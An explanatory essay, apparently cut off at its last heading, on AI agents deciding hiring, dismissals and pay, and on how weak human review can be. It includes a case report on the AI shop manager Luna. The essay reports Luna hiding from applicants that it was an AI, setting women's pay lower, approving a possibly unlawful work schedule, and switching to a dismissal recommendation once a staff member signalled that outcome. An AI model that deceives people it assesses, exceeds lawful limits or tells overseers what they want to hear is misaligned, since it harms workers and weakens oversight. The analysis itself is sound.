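# AI Agents and Decisions over People's Livelihoods: What a Human in the Loop Guarantees

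## Advice, decisions and human review: the basic distinctions

Employers and public agencies use AI systems to sort job applications, score workers' performance, set shifts and select benefit claims for investigation. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers screen applicants with automated systems. Organisations that use these systems usually give an assurance that the software only advises and a person makes the final decision. The value of that assurance to the applicant, worker or claimant depends on how much the software has already determined before a human reviewer is involved, and on what the reviewer then does.

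A livelihood decision starts, ends or materially changes a person's job, pay, access to paid work or income support. Examples include dismissing someone, turning down an application, and drawing up a new rota that cuts a part-timer from thirty hours a week to twelve, though whoever draws up the rota may not think of it as a livelihood decision.

Much of the software involved in these decisions only produces a score, but an AI agent takes actions over time with tools such as email, payments and scheduling. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term "AI agent" has no settled meaning: OpenAI speaks of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A scoring program can put a worker's name at the bottom of a list, and an agent can also write the dismissal letter, send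 it and close his payroll record.

In an invented example, a warehouse employs 200 people to pick orders, and software tracks how fast each of them works. The shift manager receives a recommendation to dismiss a worker whose pick rate has been among the lowest on the site for six weeks. The rate is correct, but the recommendation is a mistake, because the worker spent four of those weeks training new starters and the software logged the training as idle time. The shift roster would show this, but it is in a different program.

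The company makes advisory use of the AI when the system produces a score, summary or recommendation and the manager looks into the matter and makes up her own mind. In decisive use, the AI's output settles the outcome, either formally, because the company has given the system the power to end contracts, or in practice, because the manager almost always follows it. The same program sending the same message can shift from advisory to decisive use when the manager's caseload grows from three to sixty and she no longer has time to look into each case.

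The safeguard is usually called "human in the loop," which means any arrangement in which a person must act before an AI's output takes effect. The term applies equally to the Monday and the Friday.

### From advice to decision

Advisory and decisive use are the two ends of a scale. Engineers have graded automation on such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, it adopts five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. These levels are based on the user's role, which can be an operator who directs every action, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, or an observer who can only switch the agent off.

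That scale doesn't cover the worker, because he isn't the user. It is more useful for him to know what happens to him if the manager does nothing.

| What the AI does | In the warehouse | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the information | Sorts all 200 performance files, slowest picker on top | The worker keeps his job |
| Filters whom the manager sees | Sends her five files and holds back 195 | The worker keeps his job |
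| Recommends | Sends her one name, a reason and the word "dismiss" | The worker keeps his job |
| Acts unless someone stops it | Announces that it will end the contract on Friday at five | The worker loses his job on Friday |
| Acts alone | Ends the contract and records this in a log | The worker has already lost his job |

In the first three rows, the worker keeps his job if the manager does nothing. From the fourth row on, he loses it unless she acts, and in some cases even if she does. A human is therefore in the loop for the dismissal only in the first three rows, though a manager who can still press "cancel" on Thursday may well feel in charge. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, has a similar gradation, from applications that cannot act further until a user confirms the action, through ones whose automatic decisions a user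 can correct afterwards, to "human-out-of-the-loop".

Two systems can also be more alike than their formal positions suggest. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money only with its user's approval. They argue that if a simple approval is enough, the risks are similar to those of an agent that needs none. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a system can have an approver on their scale with no person in the loop.

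### Why a filter can decide

In the dismissal case, filtering looks harmless because the 195 workers whose files the manager never opens all keep their jobs. In hiring, the applicants whose files she never opens are rejected. Suppose the same warehouse advertises ten jobs and 500 people apply. The software ranks them by score, and the manager reads from the top until she has enough candidates to interview, at around the thirtieth application. The applicant ranked 400th gets a rejection email, though no person read his application or decided against him. The company can still truthfully say that the manager picked every new employee herself.

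The software in this example ranked all 500 applicants, and the ranking became a filter only when the manager stopped reading. A manager with a heap of paper might also have stopped at thirty, and the order of the heap would then have determined who went unread. But nobody would say that manager had judged the applicant in 400th place. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives a starker example, in which a tool cuts 500 CVs to a shortlist of ten and the manager glances at the list and invites all ten.

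Upturn (2021), in slides for a task force in Illinois, described hiring as a series of small decisions in which new tools rarely make the choice to hire but often automate rejections. An assurance that a human makes the final decision therefore covers only the people who reach the final stage, which most applicants don't.

The same difficulty arises under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, asked how it applies to a process with several stages. An early automated step can rule out an outcome regardless of what a person does later. Human input can be adequate overall but missing for some people, such as the 470 applicants below the manager's stopping point. It is also unclear whether "the decision" is the scoring, the manager's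 choice to stop at thirty, or the job offer. Hildebrandt (2022), reviewing the paper for Jotwell, thought the law's focus on the last step was perhaps the most significant of these problems, because earlier automated steps shape the options open to whoever takes it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice has since considered whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, rather than looking only at the formal last step.

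### What the reviewer does

Sign-off is a person's formal approval of an AI's proposal before it takes effect. When the manager clicks "approve" on the dismissal, she has given sign-off, but the click doesn't show how she reached her decision.

Substantive review is review by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. The warehouse manager would need access to the roster, a quarter of an hour to check it, enough knowledge of the work to see that four weeks of training explain the low rate, and the authority to refuse. If she lacks any one of these, the review fails, however conscientious she is. British employers told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that their hiring managers had to review candidates' "fit" scores and select people by hand, which the employers regarded as meaningful human involvement. The regulator concluded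 that in practice the tools were making the decisions on their own.

Rubber-stamping is approving a proposal without examining the case well enough to notice if the proposal is wrong. A manager who approves sixty dismissals unread has rubber-stamped all sixty, even if all the dismissals happen to be justified. Reviewers can rubber-stamp without being lazy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) quotes a description of reviewers who lack the "time, context or skills" to decide the individual case properly.

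Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can affect even a reviewer who checks the evidence. The manager might open the roster, see the four weeks of training, and still approve the dismissal because she assumes the system took them into account. Zuiderveen Borgesius attributes this to the air of rationality or infallibility that computer recommendations can have. He also mentions a less innocent motive, that following the computer can reduce the decision-maker's own responsibility. The record of the case would not show which of these explained her approval, or whether she had opened the roster at all.

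The override rate is the share of AI proposals that reviewers change or reject. If the manager receives 100 recommendations and rejects four, her override rate is 4%. Although the rate is easy to collect, it is hard to interpret, because a careful reviewer of excellent software and a careless reviewer of bad software can both have rates near zero. It also depends on what counts as a proposal. In the law firm's illustration, the manager accepted all ten names on the shortlist, so her override rate is zero. The 490 rejections aren't counted because the tool didn't present them to her.

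In an appeal, someone reconsiders a decision after it has been made, at the request of the person affected. Where Article 22 of the GDPR allows an automated decision, it gives people rights of this kind. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) lists them as the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. An appeal can bring in information that no earlier review had, such as the dismissed worker's account of what he was doing during those four weeks. But he may have lost wages by then. An appeal also requires knowing that there is something to contest, and the applicant in 400th place knows only that he received an email.

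### Three readings of one assurance

In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that builds and tests AI agents, opened a shop called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge of it, including hiring its human staff. The launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, includes the lines "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. For now."

It is a reassuring sentence, and it can mean at least three different things.

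One is that the worker's contract and pay are protected whatever the AI's output may be. The preceding sentence of the post points this way, since it states that Andon Labs itself formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Put the warehouse worker under an arrangement like that. At midnight an agent removes him from the site's roster. Nobody signs anything and nobody looks at his file, but his contract stands, and his employer goes on paying him in full and finds him a place at another site. His income is safe, while an AI alone has decided that he will no longer work at this warehouse. (Much hangs on the wording of the guarantee. Pay that the employer guarantees only until the day of dismissal would do nothing for him afterwards.)

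The sentence can also mean that a person must sign. Andon Labs also predicts that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop", which suggests that they are in it for now. In the warehouse, the manager has sixty recommendations to approve on a Friday, and she clicks sixty times. Every recommendation gets the promised human signature, but the worker has no guarantee of pay and nobody has considered his case.

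How much a promise of human sign-off guarantees also depends on which decisions it covers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists employee schedule changes among the week's decisions that no human approved first. Some schedule changes are trivial, but others take away a large part of someone's pay.

On the most demanding reading, a person judges the case independently and could decide otherwise. The words "judgment alone" fit this reading best, and it doesn't require a signature. Suppose the warehouse agent will end the worker's contract on Friday at five unless someone stops it. No approval is needed, and the worker's pay is not protected. The manager has the authority to cancel, and she nevertheless opens every file and compares it with the roster. She finds the training weeks and cancels the dismissal. Had she found good grounds for it, she could have let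 the deadline pass. The worker would then have lost his job and his income without anyone's signature, though a person would have weighed his case. This arrangement depends on her diligence, and the review stops when she is on holiday.

These promises also differ in how an outsider could check them. A lawyer can read the contract, and an auditor can count signatures in a log. But neither document records what the reviewer looked at or whether she would ever have refused, and an outsider needs to know both to tell whether she judged the case independently.

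Andon Labs has not always described its shops in the same way. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said AI agents now run real businesses, and hire staff for them, without a single human decision-maker. The "For now" is a separate problem, because the launch post presumes that humans will leave the loop as the technology advances, whereas Feng and colleagues regard an agent's autonomy as a design decision that its developers can make separately from its capability. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing one of the shop's employees, and NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reports that human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

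## A case report: the AI store manager and its first dismissal

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Luna manages, is a boutique in Cow Hollow that sells books, candles, prints and games. It opened in April 2026, and Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The dismissal took place in July. On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME exclusive, draws on the shop's management logs, which trace the decision almost message by message and show that people did much of the deciding.

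### What Luna runs and what people kept

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna decided nearly everything else, including the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and whom to hire. It works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. To buy something, customers talk to Luna on a corded telephone. In its April post, Luna also listed the bank account, sales data and staff scheduling among the things it could access.

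People kept more of the work than the phrase "AI-run shop" suggests. SFist (2026) reported at the opening that Andon Labs had signed the lease and helped with permits. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Moneywise repeats the remark but adds that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. Luna asks what it calls "the Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question is too uncertain.

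Petersson has also said that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Its staff can read the logs and send Luna instructions. The logs show that Luna needed regular direction from a staff member, according to The Indian Express, citing TIME. But the company can step in only if somebody notices the problem in time. Luna once approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder. Andon Labs, as the formal employer, bore the legal risk.

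Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Sometimes it disclosed that it was an AI only if the applicant asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". The first two people it hired did not learn in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss.

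Andon Labs' café in Stockholm recruits in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent posted the listings, screened the CVs, interviewed by phone and made the offers by itself. The company's guarantee covers only applicants who get a contract. It did not protect an applicant whom Luna rejected after ten minutes on the phone, even though an AI may well have been the only one to assess that person.

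Luna also sets the staff's pay and work rules. According to Success, it set the women's pay $2 an hour lower than the man's. With so few employees, the gap can't show a pattern of discrimination, but pay affects people's livelihoods whether or not anyone reviews it. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna saw on the security cameras that a worker was using a phone during a slow hour, then wrote stricter phone rules into the employee handbook. Petersson called that moment "dystopian".

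### The dismissal, step by step

In a thread on X, Andon Labs wrote that someone at the company had asked Luna whether the shop had basic employer rules. It had none, so Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. According to TechFeed, this was six days before the hiring. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to termination.

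One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. The worker was on time for only six, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. One day the worker was alone on the rota and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna logged six of the 17 late arrivals and did not mention the other eleven.

Andon Labs' explanation is that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An agent like Luna works from the text in the model's current context, and older notes have no effect unless something prompts it to look them up. Forgetting can't be the full explanation, though, because even a manager with no handbook might object to a shop opening an hour late. Luna and Mona, the agent in Stockholm, were consistently lenient. TechFeed reports that the two had approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

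Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes other complaints besides lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then decided against it, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the employee announced a second trip to the store, and Luna sent a message with the word "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the shop.

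Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff intervened. They told Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, in the wording that The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes. TechFeed's version is that Luna was to look for the handbook and for grounds for dismissal, in which case the first message had already named the outcome. Luna found the rule and proposed a formal warning. (TechFeed has it proposing only a spoken one.)

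The staff member replied that there had already been several offline conversations about the lateness. They added that something seemed to go wrong on each of the worker's shifts, and wrote, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Petersson later acknowledged to TIME that this was "a leading question" that signalled the desired answer.

Luna went through the worker's history and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, a breach of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna had advised giving the worker the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it, as Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) points out.

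### Had anyone warned the worker?

The shop's handbook required a formal written warning before termination, and the accounts disagree about whether anyone had issued one. If nobody had, the dismissal broke the shop's policy, and Luna's first proposal was the correct next step. Luna moved to dismissal only after the staff member's message about earlier talks.

The Indian Express describes those talks as offline conversations. In TechFeed's account, the staff member told Luna about several formal discussions, including a written warning, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also says Luna was told of previous warnings. The difference matters a great deal to the worker, because if the talks were only informal, such as a word about punctuality at the end of a shift, the company skipped the written warning step of the policy it was asking Luna to apply.

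In a third version, reported by The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna itself gave escalating warnings over several months and arranged extra training. That is hard to reconcile with the 27 late arrivals that drew no warning, or with Luna having to be told about warnings at all. Most likely, people at Andon Labs spoke to the worker themselves, Luna had no record of it, and some outlets then attributed the whole history to Luna. If so, people had been handling the discipline for some time before Luna took it up.

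Luna accepted the staff member's statement. In the accounts by The Indian Express and TechFeed, Luna goes straight from that message to its new recommendation without hearing from the worker, who could have confirmed or disputed the warnings.

### Who decided

| Part of the decision | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Wrote it, then lost track of it | Asked whether the shop had rules |
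| Initiative | Let the lateness continue | Told Luna to find the handbook |
| Facts | The record of late arrivals and other misconduct | The earlier talks with the worker |
| Direction | Proposed a warning | Asked whether the worker was "really the right fit" |
| Recommendation | Dismissal, or a final warning with a plan | |
| Decision and execution | Advised a conversation | Reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal and told the worker |

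Luna's contribution was to collect the evidence and write the reasons. This wasn't trivial, and it introduced a milder option. But Luna would not have made a recommendation in July without the staff member's messages, and after the first message it recommended a warning.

Public accounts attributed the dismissal almost entirely to the AI. Andon Labs announced on X that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". Its blog post more carefully described the case as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", although "remind" understates what was a leading question. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the AI "fired a human employee for repeated lateness". An AI wrote that summary, which the OECD says is not its official view, but human headline writers also described the AI as the one who fired the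 employee.

A person can steer an AI agent to a decision that others then attribute to the agent. This is automation bias in reverse, because the agent followed a person and gave reasons for what that person already seemed to want.

This would be hard to detect from the usual records. After Luna proposed a warning, the staff member added a fact and asked a question, and Luna withdrew the proposal without being told to. A log of final recommendations would show one dismissal proposed, one approved and an override rate of zero, although a person had in effect overridden Luna's first answer. The full chat log shows what happened, but an employer has little reason to give it to a dismissed worker.

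Andon Labs disclosed the prompting, and Petersson conceded the point about the question when TIME raised it, so the episode does not show that the company used Luna as cover. A human shop manager asked by the owner whether someone is "the right fit" will usually give the expected reply too, but everyone then understands that the owner had a part in the decision. A less open employer could send an AI manager the same messages, keep the recommendation and tell the worker that the system had assessed the case on its merits.

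Petersson says the company did not think the dismissal unethical because a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". He may be right about the timing, but that bears only on whether the worker deserved to be dismissed. It does not establish who made the decision or whether the worker had received the warning promised in the handbook.

### The company's sentence after July

Andon Labs gave an assurance that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. This was literally true of the dismissal, which involved human judgment at nearly every point. How much the assurance was worth to the worker depends on which of its three meanings is used.

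A promise that the worker's job and pay were safe whatever the AI recommended would have been broken, because the worker lost the job. The contract with Andon Labs did affect the procedure. In April Luna had written that it could "technically" fire people. In July it recommended the dismissal and Andon Labs ended the contract, so the dismissal came from a human.

The sentence was accurate as a promise of human sign-off, because people reviewed the recommendation before it took effect. If they had done nothing, the worker would have kept the job, so Luna was a recommender on the scale that classifies systems by what happens when the manager does nothing.

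It is harder to say whether anyone judged the case independently, which is the most demanding of the three meanings. The people at Andon Labs were better placed to do this than most reviewers. They knew about the earlier conversations, had the authority to refuse, and had enough time because there was only one case to review. But at least one of them had formed a view before Luna did, and Luna had heard it. Luna's agreement therefore gave the reviewers little new information, because much of its recommendation had come from their own side. The reviewers may not have included the staff member who wrote to Luna, and they may have opened the file with no fixed opinion. The Next Web mentions only "humans at the lab", and Ynet "a human team".

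This kind of review is meant to protect workers from the machine's mistakes. The most likely mistake here was a human one. The company may have confused a few conversations with a formal warning, and the reviewers worked for that company.

### The replays

Andon Labs then reran the scenario three times on each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal in every run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire the worker, Andon Labs tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The company concluded that the most advanced models would have made the same decision as Luna, and that weaker ones would have been less likely to.

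Three runs are very few for judging any single model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time will do so in all three runs in one test out of eight, and in none of them just as often, so GPT-5.6 Terra may be less of an exception than it looks. The evidence for the overall tendency is stronger, because if all seven models chose at random with even odds, four or more would recommend dismissal in all three runs in fewer than one test in a hundred.

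The reason for this tendency is less clear. A stronger model might recommend dismissal because it weighs a long record of misconduct more accurately, or because it is better at inferring what the person asking wants to hear. The replays can't distinguish these explanations if they kept the staff member's question, as a replay of the same scenario would. Andon Labs could test this by giving the models the same record with a neutral question, and then with one that leans towards keeping the worker. GPT-4o's result counts slightly against the second explanation, since it was among the models least likely to recommend dismissal, even though critics had faulted it for agreeing too readily with its users.

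The companion test on hiring comes closer to showing how much a prompt can change these systems' decisions. After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement and chose an applicant who had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and treated the many short jobs as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs then reminded them of the trouble with the dismissed employee, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs, although the application had not changed. The reminder was fair and relevant, so the change was sensible, but none of the models had shown that caution until a person gave them the reason for it.

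The caution didn't last either. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's references, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Of the 21 replays, 17 ended in the same recommendation. Andon Labs finally made the job conditional on one successful reference check. None of the references could be reached, so the applicant wasn't hired.

In this case people did stop an AI's recommendation, which shows that the company has real control over Luna. The decision also affected the livelihood of someone who had already worked a shift in the shop. In both cases the staff got what they appeared to want. They used a question in the dismissal, and the outcome was then treated as Luna's decision, whereas they imposed a rule in the applicant's case, and no headline reported that a human had overruled the AI.

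The choice of model also matters. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' wider tests of conflicts between staff and business, GLM 5.2 took the employee's side 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took the business's side 74% of the time. It is a weak source because an AI agent apparently wrote it. If the figures are right, an employer who switches models may be changing its personnel policy without discussing it with anyone.

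Reports differ on which model Luna was using. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and PYMNTS gives the same model for Luna's text-based reasoning. Andon Labs wrote that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 "at the time" of the dismissal. The company is the more reliable source on its own software, and the simplest explanation is that it upgraded Luna at some point and The Next Web repeated an older description.

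### A company reporting on its own shop

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how people read this story. *Andon Labs*, its page on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". A shop whose AI manager makes a tough personnel decision is good publicity for that business. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing, and admits that reporting on the dismissal serves the company's interests.

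Andon Labs also published details that weaken its headline, including the forgotten handbook, the reminders and the months of leniency. These details deserve more trust than the claim to a historic first, because the company had less to gain from them. Still, it chose which episode to publicise and which scenarios to replay, and most of the coverage relies on its descriptions.

This case shows that staff can lead an agent from a warning to a dismissal in a couple of messages, and that much of the press will describe the result as the agent's decision. It doesn't show how often employers lead agents to dismissals this way. With only one dismissal and no comparable shop with a human manager, we also can't judge whether AI managers dismiss people too readily or too rarely.

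The conditions were unusual too. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of nearly $7,800 a month, at which rate the money would run out in about eight more months of a three-year lease. Petersson attributes part of the loss to Luna's way of managing people. But by The Next Web's account the company never expected a profit, so it could afford a lenient manager and a slow, well-documented dismissal. An employer who needed the shop to pay its way would have less patience, and would probably not have researchers reading the logs. (The title of the OECD entry has the firing "leading to financial losses", which can't be right for losses that began months earlier.)

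Petersson expects the balance to shift from leniency towards toughness. Models are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals", he said, and if people let such models fire staff, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". Up to July, however, Luna had erred heavily towards leniency, at some cost to the business.

### Working for Luna

When Pirate Wires visited the shop in August, one of the remaining employees said, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him. He considered his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with, and was more worried that Luna wasn't making money.

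Felix Carson, as The Indian Express names him, agreed with Petersson that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. Asked whether he expected AI managers to become common, he told TIME, "I would at least hope not." Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) identifies a store lead as Felix Johnson, who is very likely the same man.

Both men kept their jobs and were speaking about their current employer. The dismissed worker remains anonymous, and the public knows about the worker's conduct only from Andon Labs, its logs and a colleague. The worker's own account might settle whether there was ever a written warning, and whether months of lateness without consequences had led the worker to think nobody minded.

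## Theory: what a reviewer would have to do to catch a wrong decision

The people at Andon Labs had one dismissal to review, and they knew the shop and the worker. Most reviewers have many more cases and know much less about each. To stop a wrong decision, a reviewer must examine the case, see the error and then override the AI. The wrong decision stands if she fails at any of these steps, so the share of errors she catches is a product:

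share of errors caught = P(examines the case) × P(sees the error, given that she examines the case) × P(overrides the AI, given that she sees the error)

Of the four requirements of substantive review, time mostly affects the first step in this chain, information and competence the second, and authority the third. Rubber-stamping is a failure at the first or second step. Automation bias can occur at the second, when the reviewer explains the evidence away, or at the third, when she trusts the software over what she has seen.

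### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The warehouse company has many sites, and its software recommends 1,000 dismissals in one year. Fifty of them are mistakes, like the case of the worker whose training weeks the software logged as idle time. The managers examine half of all cases, notice the error in 60% of the wrong ones they examine, and override the software in 80% of the cases where they notice an error. They therefore catch 24% of the mistakes (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), or 12 of the 50, and the other 38 stand.

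None of the three figures seems shocking, and a manager who usually acts on what she finds might well consider herself careful. But to catch nine mistakes in ten, she would have to succeed about 97% of the time at each step. Improving only one step has a limited effect. If the managers opened every file but changed nothing else, for example, 26 mistakes would still stand.

Managers also make mistakes. Suppose they reverse 2% of the 950 sound recommendations. That adds 19 errors and brings the total to 57, compared with 50 with no review. The override rate would be 3.1%, which could look like attentive review, although 19 of the 31 overrides would be wrong.

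The review saves 12 people from unjust dismissal, but it also keeps 19 people whom the company had good grounds to dismiss. It does more good than harm if one considers an unjust dismissal at least 1.6 times as bad as keeping someone who should have been dismissed. The two errors are harder to weigh in hiring, because with ten vacancies a mistaken reversal gives one applicant a job at another's expense.

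With more accurate software, the same managers would introduce more errors than they corrected. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the managers would catch two or three and wrongly reverse about 20 sound ones.

### Seventy-two seconds

A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. The warehouse manager needs 15 minutes to check a file against the roster, so she could properly check 32 cases a day, or 8% of them. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has described the same problem among people who oversee automated bans of Gmail accounts, saying they "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

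By a formula in Lijo (2026), *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer finds far more errors by glancing at every file than by checking a few thoroughly. The formula comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden targets. If a case contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With Lijo's illustrative κ of five minutes, a manager who spends 72 seconds on every file would find about 21% of the errors. Spending 15 minutes on a file raises the chance of finding an error in it to 95%, but she can spend that long on only 8% of the files, so she would find less than 8% of all errors.

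But the formula assumes the first minute of looking is at least as productive as any other. The warehouse manager has to open a second program and find the right weeks before there is anything to notice. If that takes two minutes, none of 400 glances of 72 seconds each will reveal a training week.

A higher volume of cases can also cancel out gains in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the output of AI systems, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

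### Rare errors and divided attention

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why people monitor machines badly, is based on industrial plants. It draws on vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which leaves open who notices when the alarm fails. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without taking them in. A reviewer can likewise sign off on a decision without taking it in.

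A manager reviewing personnel files has to respond to each one, though, so she can't simply drift off as a night-shift operator watching a dial can. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes another way the same failure can happen. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they respond by reflex.

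Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. This finding applies better than Bainbridge's half-hour limit to a manager who approves dismissals while running a shift.

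Greater accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore argues that very accurate output can be more expensive to check. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

### When checking stops paying

Checking takes time whether or not the reviewer finds a mistake. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and each check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer spends an average of five hours per wrong recommendation. If the software improves until only 0.5% are wrong, that rises to 50 hours.

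Lijo derives how long a perfectly rational checker would spend on each case. Let q be the AI's error rate, R the time needed to correct an error and c the loss from missing one, with R and c both measured in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold of κ/(c − R). Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/threshold). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The checker then spends about 12 minutes on each case if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 seconds if it is wrong 1% of the time, and no time if its error rate is below the threshold.

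The reviewer misses errors in 0.85% of all cases, whether the AI is wrong in one case in ten or one in a hundred. As long as the reviewer still does some checking, a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the people affected any safer. The exact result depends on the search formula, and Lijo found that it doesn't hold under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors.

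The weak point for livelihood decisions is the assumption that a missed error counts as 600 minutes. Lijo's ideal checker counts the harm from a missed error no matter who suffers it. A wrongful dismissal may cost the worker months of wages but take only one awkward hour of the manager's time. If she counts only her own hour, the threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and even if she is neither lazy nor biased, it is rational for her to approve unread every recommendation from software that is wrong one time in twenty.

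Trusting the AI too much also looks efficient. In the same example, a checker who thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes per case, but the errors she lets through leave a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Distrusting the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual number of errors, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

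*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) finds a related result in a model of academic peer review, where reviewers can decline, do the work, or accept and shirk. Once AI is good enough, shirking becomes worthwhile, so people who would have declined now accept, and average effort falls. Warehouse managers usually can't decline, so only the result about effort applies to them.

### Seeing only what the AI shows

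Reviewers cannot detect some errors from the information they are shown. If the manager's screen shows a pick rate, a ranking and a paragraph of reasons, all from the same software, she can reread it and still not learn about the training weeks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, makes the general point that a human check is limited by what the reviewer can observe.

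Bainbridge argued that a company gives an operator "an impossible task" when it automates a decision because the computer makes it better than she does, and then asks her to check the computer. She can't follow the calculation at the machine's speed, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the company has already found her judgement inadequate.

The argument is stronger for a chemical plant than for a personnel office. A manager doesn't need to recalculate a ranking to know that somebody spent four weeks training new starters. Her review is useful because she can know things that aren't in the software's data. The employer can help by showing her the roster next to the recommendation or having her speak to the worker first. A reviewer who has only the CV that the software has already scored can add much less.

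Poor information can also lead people to override a machine that is right. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started.

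### The price of disagreeing

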